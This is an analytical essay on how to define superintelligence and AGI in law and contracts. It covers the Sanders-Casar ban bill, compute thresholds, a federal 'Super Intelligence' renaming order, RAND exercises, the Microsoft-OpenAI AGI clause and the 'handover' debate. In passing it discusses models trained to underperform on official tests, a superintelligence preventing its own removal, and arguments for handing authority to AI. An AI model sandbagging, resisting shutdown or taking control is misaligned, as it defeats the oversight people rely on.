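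The list would also cover systems that nobody worries about. It includes deceiving humans, and a poker program that beat professional players in 2017 did so partly by bluffing. A judge would no doubt try to exempt the program, perhaps by interpreting "deceive" in light of the bill's purpose. But the law would then depend on which kinds of deception judges considered dangerous, and a developer could not learn that from the text. The phrase "could lead to" might widen the ban further, since faster chips and better mathematics teaching could both lead to superintelligence. How far the ban reached would depend largely on whether courts treated the six traits as a complete list or only as examples.

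Roll Call reports that Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, and that he was excited about "medical breakthroughs". The weapons trait makes such breakthroughs harder to deliver, because a system that designs proteins for new medicines needs much of the knowledge that would help someone design a toxin. An AI that was superhuman at medical research but had no other skills might well be illegal under this clause, even though it would not be a superintelligence under the main definition.

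### What the critics object to

Schlangen objects that the bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for any harm they had done. Citing the sponsors' words, he argues that it would outlaw the AI that leading companies develop today. He thinks that people could dispute whether doubling the pace of research progress counts as "greatly" accelerating it, but that "automate" needs no such qualifier.

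Schlangen may be too confident in his reading of "automate". The bill refers to a capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate the process of artificial intelligence research and development", and a company could argue that AI automates many steps in that process while people still run the process as a whole. Narayanan drew the same distinction when he warned against reading too much into Anthropic's chart. The sponsors' press release would not settle the question, because judges give more weight to a statute's text than to its sponsors' statements to reporters. However, Schlangen is clearly right about hacking, and one trait is enough to meet the bill's definition.

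He also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless people, who know of a serious risk and go ahead anyway, as well as those who break the law on purpose. This matters because developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it. The largest companies would have little excuse, since the bill's sponsors have told them publicly that current models already have banned traits, and the next model will presumably have them too. Organizations further from the frontier could not easily tell whether they were breaking the law. "Possess" and "fund" are broad enough to include, for example, a university that keeps a copy of a free model on its computers, or a pension fund with shares in a start-up.

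In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus opposed the plan on the day Sanders announced it. Marcus had told the Senate in 2023 that America needed an AI agency, and he thinks a long pause may be necessary, but he called a permanent ban by one country on all research into superhuman AI too broad and thought it would leave America behind. He also called the plan naive about benchmarking (measuring AI with standard tests) and warned that it would let authoritarians "play games with the rules".

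Marcus doesn't say what those games would be, but a government that controlled the choice of tests could pick ones on which a rival's model exceeded human performance and a friend's fell just short. An AI company could also train its model to do badly on the official test for a banned ability without removing the ability. Gun manufacturers did something similar after Congress banned assault weapons in 1994. The law identified many of the weapons by features such as bayonet mounts, so manufacturers removed a few features and went on selling very similar guns.

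Marcus prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. It would let companies keep developing narrow tools and systems well below the current frontier, but they could develop systems of "greater combined intelligence, generality, and autonomy" only after showing an independent authority that they could control them. Marcus likes this because it gives companies a standard to meet, whereas only an act of Congress could lift a permanent ban.

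Aguirre's terms are no more exact than the bill's. A company and a regulator could argue at length over what counts as "significantly below the current frontier" or "sufficient" control. But they would argue before the company built the system, and if the company lost, the regulator would usually refuse permission. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, as its critics read it, a company might lose the same argument in a criminal trial. Vague wording does much less harm in a licensing scheme, which is how governments already deal with terms like "safe and effective" when companies apply to sell medicines.

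### What the drafters could reply

The best reply to Schlangen's general complaint is that a ban on superintelligence has to take effect before anyone builds one. Police can act after a burglary, but supporters of this ban believe that a superintelligence could prevent its own removal. Under the sponsors' summary, the new department would have to "supervise the destruction" of any superintelligence, which assumes that it could still be destroyed. Anyone who takes the danger seriously would rather stop the work earlier, as the law does in other areas. For example, people can go to prison for possessing explosives with a criminal purpose, even if they haven't used them.

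This justifies having a list of precursors, but not necessarily this one. A useful precursor appears late enough that the definition doesn't cover ordinary software, and early enough to leave time to act. Deception appears far too early. The ability to do AI research with little human help is a better candidate, because most accounts of an intelligence explosion, including Good's in 1965, depend on it. The sponsors also compare the bill's 20-year sentence to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but an inspector can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, and no comparable measurement exists for a capacity to deceive.

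The drafters could also say that courts often interpret broad terms. American antitrust law has banned agreements "in restraint of trade" since 1890. Taken literally, that phrase would cover almost any contract, yet executives have gone to prison under the law. Judges worked out over decades which agreements the phrase covered, and companies adapted to their rulings.

But American judges are stricter when a criminal law is so vague that people cannot tell what it forbids. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes posing "a serious potential risk" of injury, after courts had disagreed for years about which crimes those were. A ban on traits that "could lead to" superintelligence would invite a similar challenge. Antitrust judges also had many cases to learn from, and could correct an early mistake in a later one. If the sponsors are right about the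 danger, judges might not get a second important case about superintelligence in which to correct a mistake made in the first.

The bill's supporters would do better to rely on the department they want to create. It would have expert advisers and could publish rules on which test results count as a banned trait, and companies could read those rules before training a model. Much of the vagueness would then be temporary. The pause already works roughly like this, because it ends once the department has clear rules. If Congress wanted the same for the rest of the bill, it could postpone the criminal penalties until the department had defined the traits.

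### A ban on recursive self-improvement

Casar has since suggested a narrower target. In November 2026, the day after METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, he posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement. He then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on it would be an important priority for the next Congress and might attract Republicans. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna also planned a temporary ban on recursive AI, as part of a wider bill.

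When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the bill he had introduced. Schlangen found that this bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it. The skinny bill would therefore need new drafting.

Recursive self-improvement is in one respect a much better target for a law than superintelligence, because a company does it on its own computers and the work leaves records. An inspector could check who designed each experiment, who wrote the code and who approved the next training run, without first deciding how intelligent the system was.

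It is harder to say how much of this work AI must do before the law applies. Engineers have used AI to help write AI software for years, and even Schmidt has been inconsistent about whether such help counts. If the law banned any contribution by AI, companies would have to give up tools that almost every programmer uses. But a ban that applied only when no human took part would be easy to evade, since a company could have an employee approve the AI's work once a day.

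Congress could instead list the decisions that people must make themselves, such as what to train next and whether to release it, and require them to understand the reasons. It could also limit how much AI may speed up research, but enforcing that limit would depend on estimates as rough as METR's. A company could estimate a speed-up of 1.7 times from the same records that led a regulator to estimate 2.5.

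### Laws that count operations

Legislatures that have passed laws on advanced AI have mostly avoided the word "superintelligence". California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Congress may take a similar approach, as the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Obernolte's office lists "frontier model" and "catastrophic risk" among the bill's defined terms.

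Both laws also refer to harms. SB 53 requires developers to plan for catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few kinds of behaviour, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading the developer's control. "Expert-level" is a stricter standard than the Sanders-Casar bill's "uplift", which even a textbook might provide. The EU law also bans some uses of AI outright, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, however capable the system is. A court can count injuries and identify uses without a theory of intelligence, but it can count injuries only after they happen. SB 53 therefore uses harms to define what companies must prepare for, and relies on the number of operations to determine which companies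 have this duty.

A threshold based on the number of operations is easy to apply because it depends on things a company has to know anyway. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs them at 40 per cent of capacity. Together they perform 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or 4 × 10¹⁸, operations a second. They will reach 10²⁵ operations after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, and 10²⁶ after about 290 days. The company can calculate this before it switches the chips on, so the threshold gives more warning than any definition based on ability. An inspector can check the calculation against purchase records and electricity bills.

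The five thresholds below look alike, but they lead to very different obligations.

| Text | Status | Operations in training | What happens above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | law | more than 10²⁵ | the company has to assess and reduce systemic risks, unless it persuades the European Commission that there are none |
| SB 53 | law | more than 10²⁶ | the company has to publish information about safety and report serious incidents, with extra duties if its revenue exceeds $500 million |
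| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | proposed | more than 10²⁶ | the company has to join a federal testing programme |
| Sanders-Casar bill | proposed | 10²⁵ or more | development stops until a new department has rules, and then requires a charter |
| MIRI's draft treaty | proposed by a research organisation | more than 10²⁴ | nobody may train the model |

What regulators care about is ability or danger, and computing power is only a stand-in for them. It was a fairly good one in the early 2020s, when larger training runs reliably produced more capable models. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the amount needed for a given level of performance at predicting text had been halving about every eight months. If a model takes *C*₀ operations today, a model of equal ability would take

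*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ × 2^(−*t*/8)

operations after *t* months. At that rate, a company could match a 10²⁶ model with only 10²⁵ operations after about 27 months. A model that had been subject to SB 53 would then have an equally capable successor that was not. The estimate is uncertain, and the researchers thought the true figure could be anywhere from about 5 to 14 months, but even at the slow end the same thing would happen within four years.

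Individual models can depart from the trend. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, a weaker model it released about six months earlier. Companies can also make a finished model more capable by letting it work longer on each question, which takes a lot of computing power that doesn't count as training.

A fixed threshold can also come to cover too much. As chips become cheaper and companies richer, more developers exceed it. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ operations by June 2025, up from one or two in early 2023. The threshold can therefore burden firms well behind the frontier while missing an efficient model close to it. In the 1990s, American export controls on computers came to cover ordinary machines in the same way.

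California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made the opposite complaint when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, in 2024. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* quotes his veto message, in which he warned that a law aimed only at the largest models could create "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10²⁶ threshold. His objection applies less strongly to SB 53, because that law mostly requires companies to publish and report information, and a misplaced threshold does less damage when the duties are light.

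Lawmakers can let someone revise the threshold, but they differ on who that should be. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold unless the European Parliament or member governments object. In California, a state department will review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress passed another law approving it. That requirement would protect companies from an overeager official, but Congress passes few laws about AI, and eight months is a short time for it to pass one.

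The EU has another safeguard, because its threshold only creates a presumption. A company whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is harmless, and the Commission can designate a model below it if that model is unusually capable. The underlying test is whether a model matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models. The Sanders-Casar summary uses a similar phrase, but it compares models with humans. Under the EU test, officials can give two models the same questions and don't have to decide which human to compare them with. OpenAI's leaders have proposed a similar measure, based on how well a model predicts text, for deciding how fast companies should advance.

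MIRI, whose researchers think superintelligence would probably kill everyone, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that deals with the problem of efficiency more drastically. It defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which is close to the second definition in the Sanders-Casar bill. Inspectors could enforce the treaty without applying that definition. They would limit training runs to 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². All but very small clusters of AI chips would have to be kept where inspectors could monitor them. The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient methods, because otherwise a fixed limit would permit more capable models every year.

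MIRI's treaty is probably the most enforceable ban on superintelligence that anyone has drafted, but it would also ban a great deal else. Training GPT-4 took about twenty times as many operations as the treaty allows, so nobody could train another model in the same way, although people have used GPT-4 to write emails since 2023 without ill effect. MIRI accepts this because no one knows how many operations a superintelligence would take, and it would rather set the limit too low than too high. A legislature that wanted to ban only superintelligence could not use a computing threshold.

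## What happened when the US government renamed AI "Super Intelligence"?

On 29 September 2026, the White House instructed US federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence" (SI), including their email spam filters. At the time, members of Congress were trying to define superintelligence, the term for the most dangerous AI, narrowly enough to ban it.

### From a speech to an order

President Trump proposed the name in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that "super" won 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes, and that the order mentions no other consultation.

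The day after the speech, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, addressed the UN Security Council. According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), he described SI as a source of economic growth and scientific discovery, and argued against new international bodies that might hold back innovation. He also talked about American work to test models, coordinate cybersecurity and help the police deal with harmful uses. These are the usual topics of AI policy, and none of them requires a machine that surpasses human beings.

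Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), after meeting with technology executives. The executives signed a separate "SI accord" the same day (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to say that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

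In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, as Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Trump also posted that people who refused to adopt the new name were "THE ENEMY!"

### What the order changes

As far as the law permits, agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports, policy papers and other non-statutory documents. Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording until they are amended. A 2025 contract to supply "AI" therefore remains valid, but the next invitation to bid may use the term "SI".

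The order gives SI the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already had in a federal statute, 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). Trump's January 2025 order on AI, printed in the Federal Register (2025), used the same definition, so the old and new labels cover the same systems.

Under that definition, AI is a machine-based system that works towards objectives set by people, making predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment. The statute adds that such systems take in information about their surroundings, automatically turn it into a model, and use the model to work out what to do or report.

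A spam filter counts as SI under the definition. People give it the objective of keeping junk out of an inbox, it learns from past messages what junk looks like, and it decides where each new message should go. The definition sets no minimum level of ability, so it also covers Claude Fable 5.2 and would cover a machine that outperformed every living scientist.

The new term is surprisingly easy to apply. An official who could tell in August whether a program was AI can now tell whether it is SI, without comparing it with any human. The hard cases are very simple programs, such as a spreadsheet that fits a trend line to last year's sales, whereas for superintelligence they are the most capable systems, where evidence is much harder to get. But a term this broad is easy to apply because it leaves out how capable or dangerous a system is, which is the question that makes superintelligence hard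 to regulate.

### The definition due in November

The order gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition of SI for Congress, including any changes to the statutory definition of AI. No proposal appears to have become public by early December. Eight days after the deadline, Giella (2026) looked at the order's effects in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* and did not mention one. Kratsios may have submitted a proposal privately, or he may be late.

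His choice could matter more than anything the order has done so far. Wiley expects the proposal to build on his Security Council speech. The proposal could affect the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, the CHIPS and Science Act, and the laws that authorise federal AI research and standards work.

The simplest proposal would swap the labels in those laws and leave the definition unchanged, so the same programmes would continue under another name. Kratsios could instead define SI more narrowly, perhaps as only the most capable systems. The term would then distinguish those systems from other AI, but Congress would have to keep "artificial intelligence" as well. Otherwise, a research programme on spotting crop disease with a small image classifier might no longer fit the law that funds it. The worst of the three would be a definition based on the order's praise of today's systems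 for amplifying "human ingenuity", because nobody can measure that and even simple tools such as pencils do it.

### The case for a new name

The White House's main reason is that AI has advanced beyond what its old name describes. According to the order, which Giella quotes, frontier systems now go well beyond copying human intelligence or automating parts of it. Stanciuc reports that the White House also objected, in a fact sheet, that the old name implies these tools merely copy human thinking.

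Many people with no interest in helping Trump also dislike the name "artificial intelligence". Sinha, for example, blames it for leading the public to judge computers by comparison with human minds. But the new name would not resolve her objection, because it keeps "intelligence", which invites the comparison, and drops "artificial", which at least reminds people that they are dealing with a machine.

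Trump's complaint about "artificial" depends on whether people take the word to mean fake, as in artificial flowers, or made by people, as in artificial light. McCarthy's 1955 proposal did describe making a machine "simulate" intelligence, so the White House has a point about imitation. Its claim that current technology far exceeds what people envisioned then is weaker, because the proposal covered every feature of intelligence and included machines that improve themselves. Today's systems are far beyond anything McCarthy could have built, but not obviously beyond what he had in mind.

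The reasons also concern only frontier systems, while the order renames all AI. Someone could agree that a model that solves open problems in physics deserves a grander name and still see no reason to give that name to a spam filter. If the White House had applied "Super Intelligence" only to frontier models, people would have argued about whether those models deserved it, but the term would have given readers some information about them.

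### A word that already had a meaning

Within hours of the UN speech, critics objected that the name was already in use. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, described Trump as rebranding AI with "an existing term of art". Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) made the same objection.

Jason Blazakis goes further in a Talking Points Memo opinion piece, *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026). He thinks the change is about more than terminology because Trump has entered a dispute over whether AI will lead to a utopia or a dystopia. Optimists such as the investor Marc Andreessen expect powerful AI to bring prosperity. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect a superintelligence to cause human extinction unless people first learn to control it. Blazakis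 is right that the order's language, such as "limitless opportunities", sounds like the optimists'. But the new name also makes the dispute harder to describe, because both sides are arguing about superintelligence in the older sense, and a reader who has learned only the federal meaning can't tell that from the name.

The administration could reply that governments often give ordinary words special meanings. The space and the capitals distinguish its term from the researchers' one in a carefully edited report, but not on the radio, where the two terms sound identical, or in the many newspapers that capitalise every important word in a headline.

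Trump seems mainly to have wanted a more impressive name for AI. The Truth Social vote is some evidence that the White House wasn't trying to take a useful word away from its critics, since a win for "superior intelligence" would have left the meaning of "superintelligence" unchanged.

He does not always use the new name in the order's sense himself. While defending it on 4 December, he called the technology "super", then added that "sometimes it might be too super" and that people had to be a little careful about that. This worry makes more sense for a machine that might escape human control than for tax software. If the person who chose the name mixes the two meanings within a few sentences, other people probably will too.

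### Who uses the new name

Giella found federal officials "mostly compliant", although several agencies were still using both names. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, an initiative to strengthen the AI supply chain, calls it the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but also uses "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced research awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects listed from its Office of Science have "AI" in their names. Two of these, AI-extended Interfacial Separations (AXIS) and the Multi-agent AI Expert for Subsurface Reasoning and Optimization (MAESTRO), have acronyms that would no longer match their names if "Super Intelligence" replaced "AI".

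The menu on the White House's own web page for the order still listed "Lead the World in AI" among the administration's top priorities. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops voluntary standards for AI, posted a notice that it was updating its communications.

Most of what Giella's headline calls "confusion" looks like unfinished editing. Nobody at the State Department seems to have misunderstood which technology Pax Silica concerns. Applicants probably chose the names of the energy projects, and a project can keep its name when the government changes its terminology. The survey shows that the new term has not fully replaced the old one, but it does not show that officials disagree about what the new term covers.

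Outside the executive branch, the resistance to the new name is deliberate. On 30 September, the day after Trump signed his order, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed order N-10-26, under which state agencies will keep using "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". The two orders contradict each other but don't conflict legally, because a president can't tell state employees which terms to use.

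Congress is also free to ignore the order. On 1 December Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, guaranteed that from 2027 Congress would not use "SI" for AI in general, though one member can't ensure that. He made an exception for a frontier language model that has reached "the high bar of super intelligence" or is close to it. This adds another meaning, since researchers usually apply "superintelligence" only to systems that have already reached that level.

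| System | Federal agencies | California agencies | Congress, if Lieu is right | Bostrom's definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spam filter | Super Intelligence | artificial intelligence | artificial intelligence | not superintelligence |
| A leading language model of late 2026 | Super Intelligence | artificial intelligence | depends on what counts as "close" | not superintelligence |
| A language model far better than the best humans at nearly everything | Super Intelligence | artificial intelligence | SI | superintelligence |

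Shared reference has therefore got worse. Before September, people disagreed about where superintelligence began, but hardly anyone would have applied the word to a spam filter. Federal policy now applies "Super Intelligence", capitalised and written as two words, to spam filters too. Inside the executive branch, shared reference is as good as it was for "AI", since the definition is the same. The problem arises when federal officials communicate with anyone else.

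Wiley warns of practical problems if federal terms diverge from those in state laws, international standards and companies' own compliance rules. For now, a company that sells the same product to a federal agency and to California can handle the difference with a line in its contracts saying that "SI" means AI as the statute defines it. That would no longer be enough if Congress adopted a new definition of SI and California kept the old one for AI, because a product might then fall under one government's rules and not the other's.

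### Two meanings in one news story

On 23 September, the day after Trump's UN speech, Roll Call reported that Sanders and Casar had proposed banning "superintelligence". Six days later the President inaugurated "the Era of Super Intelligence". Someone who read only the headlines might conclude that Sanders wanted to outlaw every AI product the government uses, or that Trump had committed the country to building the machines that Sanders considers too dangerous.

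Neither conclusion follows. The Sanders-Casar bill, S. 5493, has its own definitions, which a court would apply if the bill became law. An executive order can't rewrite them, and Order 14434 leaves statutes alone. The bill's definitions are already hard to apply, but the order doesn't make them harder to apply.

If the bill passed while the order was still in force, however, officials would need both terms in their correspondence. A company could receive one federal letter praising its "Super Intelligence", meaning its AI, and another threatening to prosecute it for superintelligence. Its lawyers would understand the difference, but its customers might confuse the two.

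News reports have already begun to mix the terms. Giella explains that the technology industry writes "superintelligence" as one word while Trump writes it as two capitalised words, but her headline and summary of the order use the one-word form for Trump's term. She also quotes Guy Zidkia, who runs an AI company. He defines superintelligence much as Bostrom does, then says that adopting the term recognises where the industry is already heading. A reader could easily infer that the government had declared such machines to be here, or nearly here. The same article also uses the older meaning when it reports a warning from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, about systems "1000x smarter" than people, and Sanders's renewed call for a ban.

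People can misunderstand the new name in two ways. Those who take it at face value may expect too much of ordinary software. Those who learn that "Super Intelligence" includes ordinary software may stop worrying when a scientist warns about superintelligence. Nobody yet knows how common either misunderstanding is. The White House has also started a Super Intelligence competition for children, some of whom may learn the federal meaning first.

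Courts could still become involved if a document uses "superintelligence" without defining it. Suppose an AI company signs a contract in 2027 promising not to develop "superintelligence", and its partner later sues. A judge looking for the ordinary meaning would find decades of books and papers about machines far beyond human ability, but also thousands of federal web pages that use almost the same word for any AI. The judge would probably choose the older meaning, because an AI company is unlikely to have promised to stop developing AI. But the partner's lawyers could seriously argue that the word covers any AI, which they could not have done in August 2026.

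## Do unclear terms change governance decisions?

Governments and companies often have to make decisions before anyone has settled what a word means. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise run by RAND, a nonprofit research organisation that often works for the American government. Players had to advise the President about AGI, and their advice depended partly on what they thought AGI was.

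### A crisis rehearsed six times

In a scenario that RAND ran six times, players act as senior members of the National Security Council. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party will spend $200 billion on an attempt to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company says its system has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI, and asks for direct government support. In each turn, the players discuss options from their imaginary staffs and recommend a course to the President.

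Girven, who writes about the series for RAND, describes its players as policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. In a companion report, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain that a session lasts two hours, requires no preparation and has 10 to 16 players. Of the 50 people who took part in the four runs of their scenario, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts, 15 of them junior. In one run, 11 of the 12 players were analysts.

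Predd and colleagues found that players' recommendations in the AGI exercise depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how each player defined AGI. Players also differed over how drastically to act. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, which would have meant skipping the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about safety were more willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. Players stressed that the government needed to understand frontier AI better, since they had to judge whether the Chinese plan and the company's announcement were credible.

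Two definitions of AGI that Smith and colleagues mention show how this could happen. One is a system that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a human. A player using this definition would take "AGI" to mean that the company has acquired a large supply of capable workers, which it might need years to put to good use. The other defines AGI by its ability to reach superhuman levels rapidly. A player using that definition would think the system could be far beyond any rival within weeks, and would have a much better reason to skip the usual procedures.

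An agreed definition would not have removed this disagreement. If the facilitator had told everyone to use the human-level definition, the players would still have had to guess whether the system could improve itself quickly. The word mattered partly because some players' definitions contained a prediction that a player could adopt without noticing.

An exercise like this can show which questions people's advice depends on, but not how much difference a definition makes, because nobody assigned the definitions. A player who already wanted to race China may have chosen the definition that made racing look urgent. RAND could test this by putting one definition in half of the groups' briefings and another in the rest. That would be realistic, since RAND had run its nine scenarios a total of 52 times by October 2025.

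In the companion exercise, the definition of AGI made no visible difference to the players' decisions. A cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the players had to respond before they knew whether China, terrorists or a runaway AI was responsible. They wanted to prepare for a wider conflict if it was China, but they needed China's help to lock down networks if it was an AI. They could hardly do both, so they wanted to know who had attacked, but nobody needed to know whether the attacker qualified as AGI. The players also found measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

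### A contract that depended on AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI gave the term "AGI" legal force in their partnership. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) starts with Microsoft's 2019 investment, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter already defined AGI in terms of economically valuable work, but Willison points out that a contract needs something more concrete.

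Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed on a more concrete definition in 2023. According to a report in The Information that Willison quotes, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Even with an exact figure, someone would have had to judge whether a system could earn that much before it had done so. The Decoder noted that OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, so the threshold could be many years away. A late date suited Microsoft because it would keep its rights until then.

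By 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft were in bitter negotiations. OODA Loop's *OpenAI, Microsoft Rift Hinges on How Smart AI Can Get* reports that the partnership's future depended partly on the meaning of AGI, and that Microsoft was "fighting hard" to stop OpenAI from limiting its access to future technology. In October they reached a new agreement, which required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration that AGI had arrived (OpenAI, 2025). The agreement also reduced the consequences of such a declaration.

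| Agreement | How the companies would know AGI had arrived | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | no public test beyond OpenAI's charter | Microsoft would lose its commercial rights |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits | Microsoft would lose its commercial rights |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declared it and a panel of experts agreed | revenue sharing and Microsoft's exclusive rights would end, as would its access to confidential research methods (which would end after 2030 anyway), but it would keep rights to models and products through 2032 |
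| April 2026 | no test needed | apparently nothing |

In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that they had not changed their contract's definition of AGI or the process for recognising it. Two months later they amended the agreement again, so that OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in effect.

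The clause affected decisions while it lasted, because the two companies had to bargain over a word that each had reason to interpret differently. But their dispute was about access and money, and they settled it by trading concessions. OpenAI became free to sell its products through any cloud provider, while Microsoft kept a non-exclusive licence through 2032 and stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. They didn't have to agree on what AGI is, because the new agreement uses dates instead. Regulators can seldom substitute a date for a definition, because a regulator who wants to stop a dangerous system has to act whenever one appears.

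Five months after the companies dropped the clause, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that AGI was here. Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft's lawyers would have had to ask whether his remark was a formal declaration. A panel of experts might then have had to settle, within weeks, a question that researchers have disputed for decades.

### What "handing over" covers

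A dispute in November 2026 involved vaguer terms and no contract. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Her sources described a consensus among some employees that people will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it. The headline described this as "surrendering human free will".

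Executives at other companies had already objected to the idea, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have "agency over the future".

Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had said that people would want AI to take over in "life-critical" cases, where someone's safety depends on the decision, and that AI systems might one day lead research teams and give orders to their human members. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. But he had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

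Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern society, which he called "a terrible idea", and letting it complete a task. He had a "mixed" view of letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish, and thought society might need to limit how independently AI builds the next generation of AI.

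Altman had used the same words. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him calling a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", and suggests that the executives may be less divided than they sound. Amodei made a similar point more bluntly in Mills (2026), *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, accusing rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with Amodei's criticism of the slogans.

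Much of the quarrel was therefore about what the words meant. "Handing over" can mean letting AI finish a job, giving it the final say over a whole class of decisions, or giving it power that people can't take back. Amodei supports letting AI finish some jobs and opposes government by AI. His remark about life-critical cases falls under the second meaning, which his distinction doesn't clearly cover. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his reply did not address his earlier remarks.

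Suppose a health service lets an AI decide which patients receive donated livers. The AI is completing a task, and the case for using it is strong if it saves more lives than a committee of doctors would. But it is also governing, because it has to decide whether a young patient should come before an older one who has waited longer. Someone who accepts Amodei's distinction between completing tasks and governing could sincerely classify the system as either.

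People also used the same language to predict an outcome and to recommend it. In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, says the AI industry has a "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the driving force in society. He says people hold this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) quotes one such person at a large AI lab. He said that permanent rule by AI was not his "preferred outcome", but that he saw no other option after superintelligence, which he thought nobody could now stop.

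This affects how many supporters the idea appears to have. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports a handover. Williams clearly defines "handoverism" as the belief that humanity *should* give ultimate control to an all-powerful AI. The man at the lab does not obviously hold that belief, but someone who asked him only what he expected might count him as a supporter.

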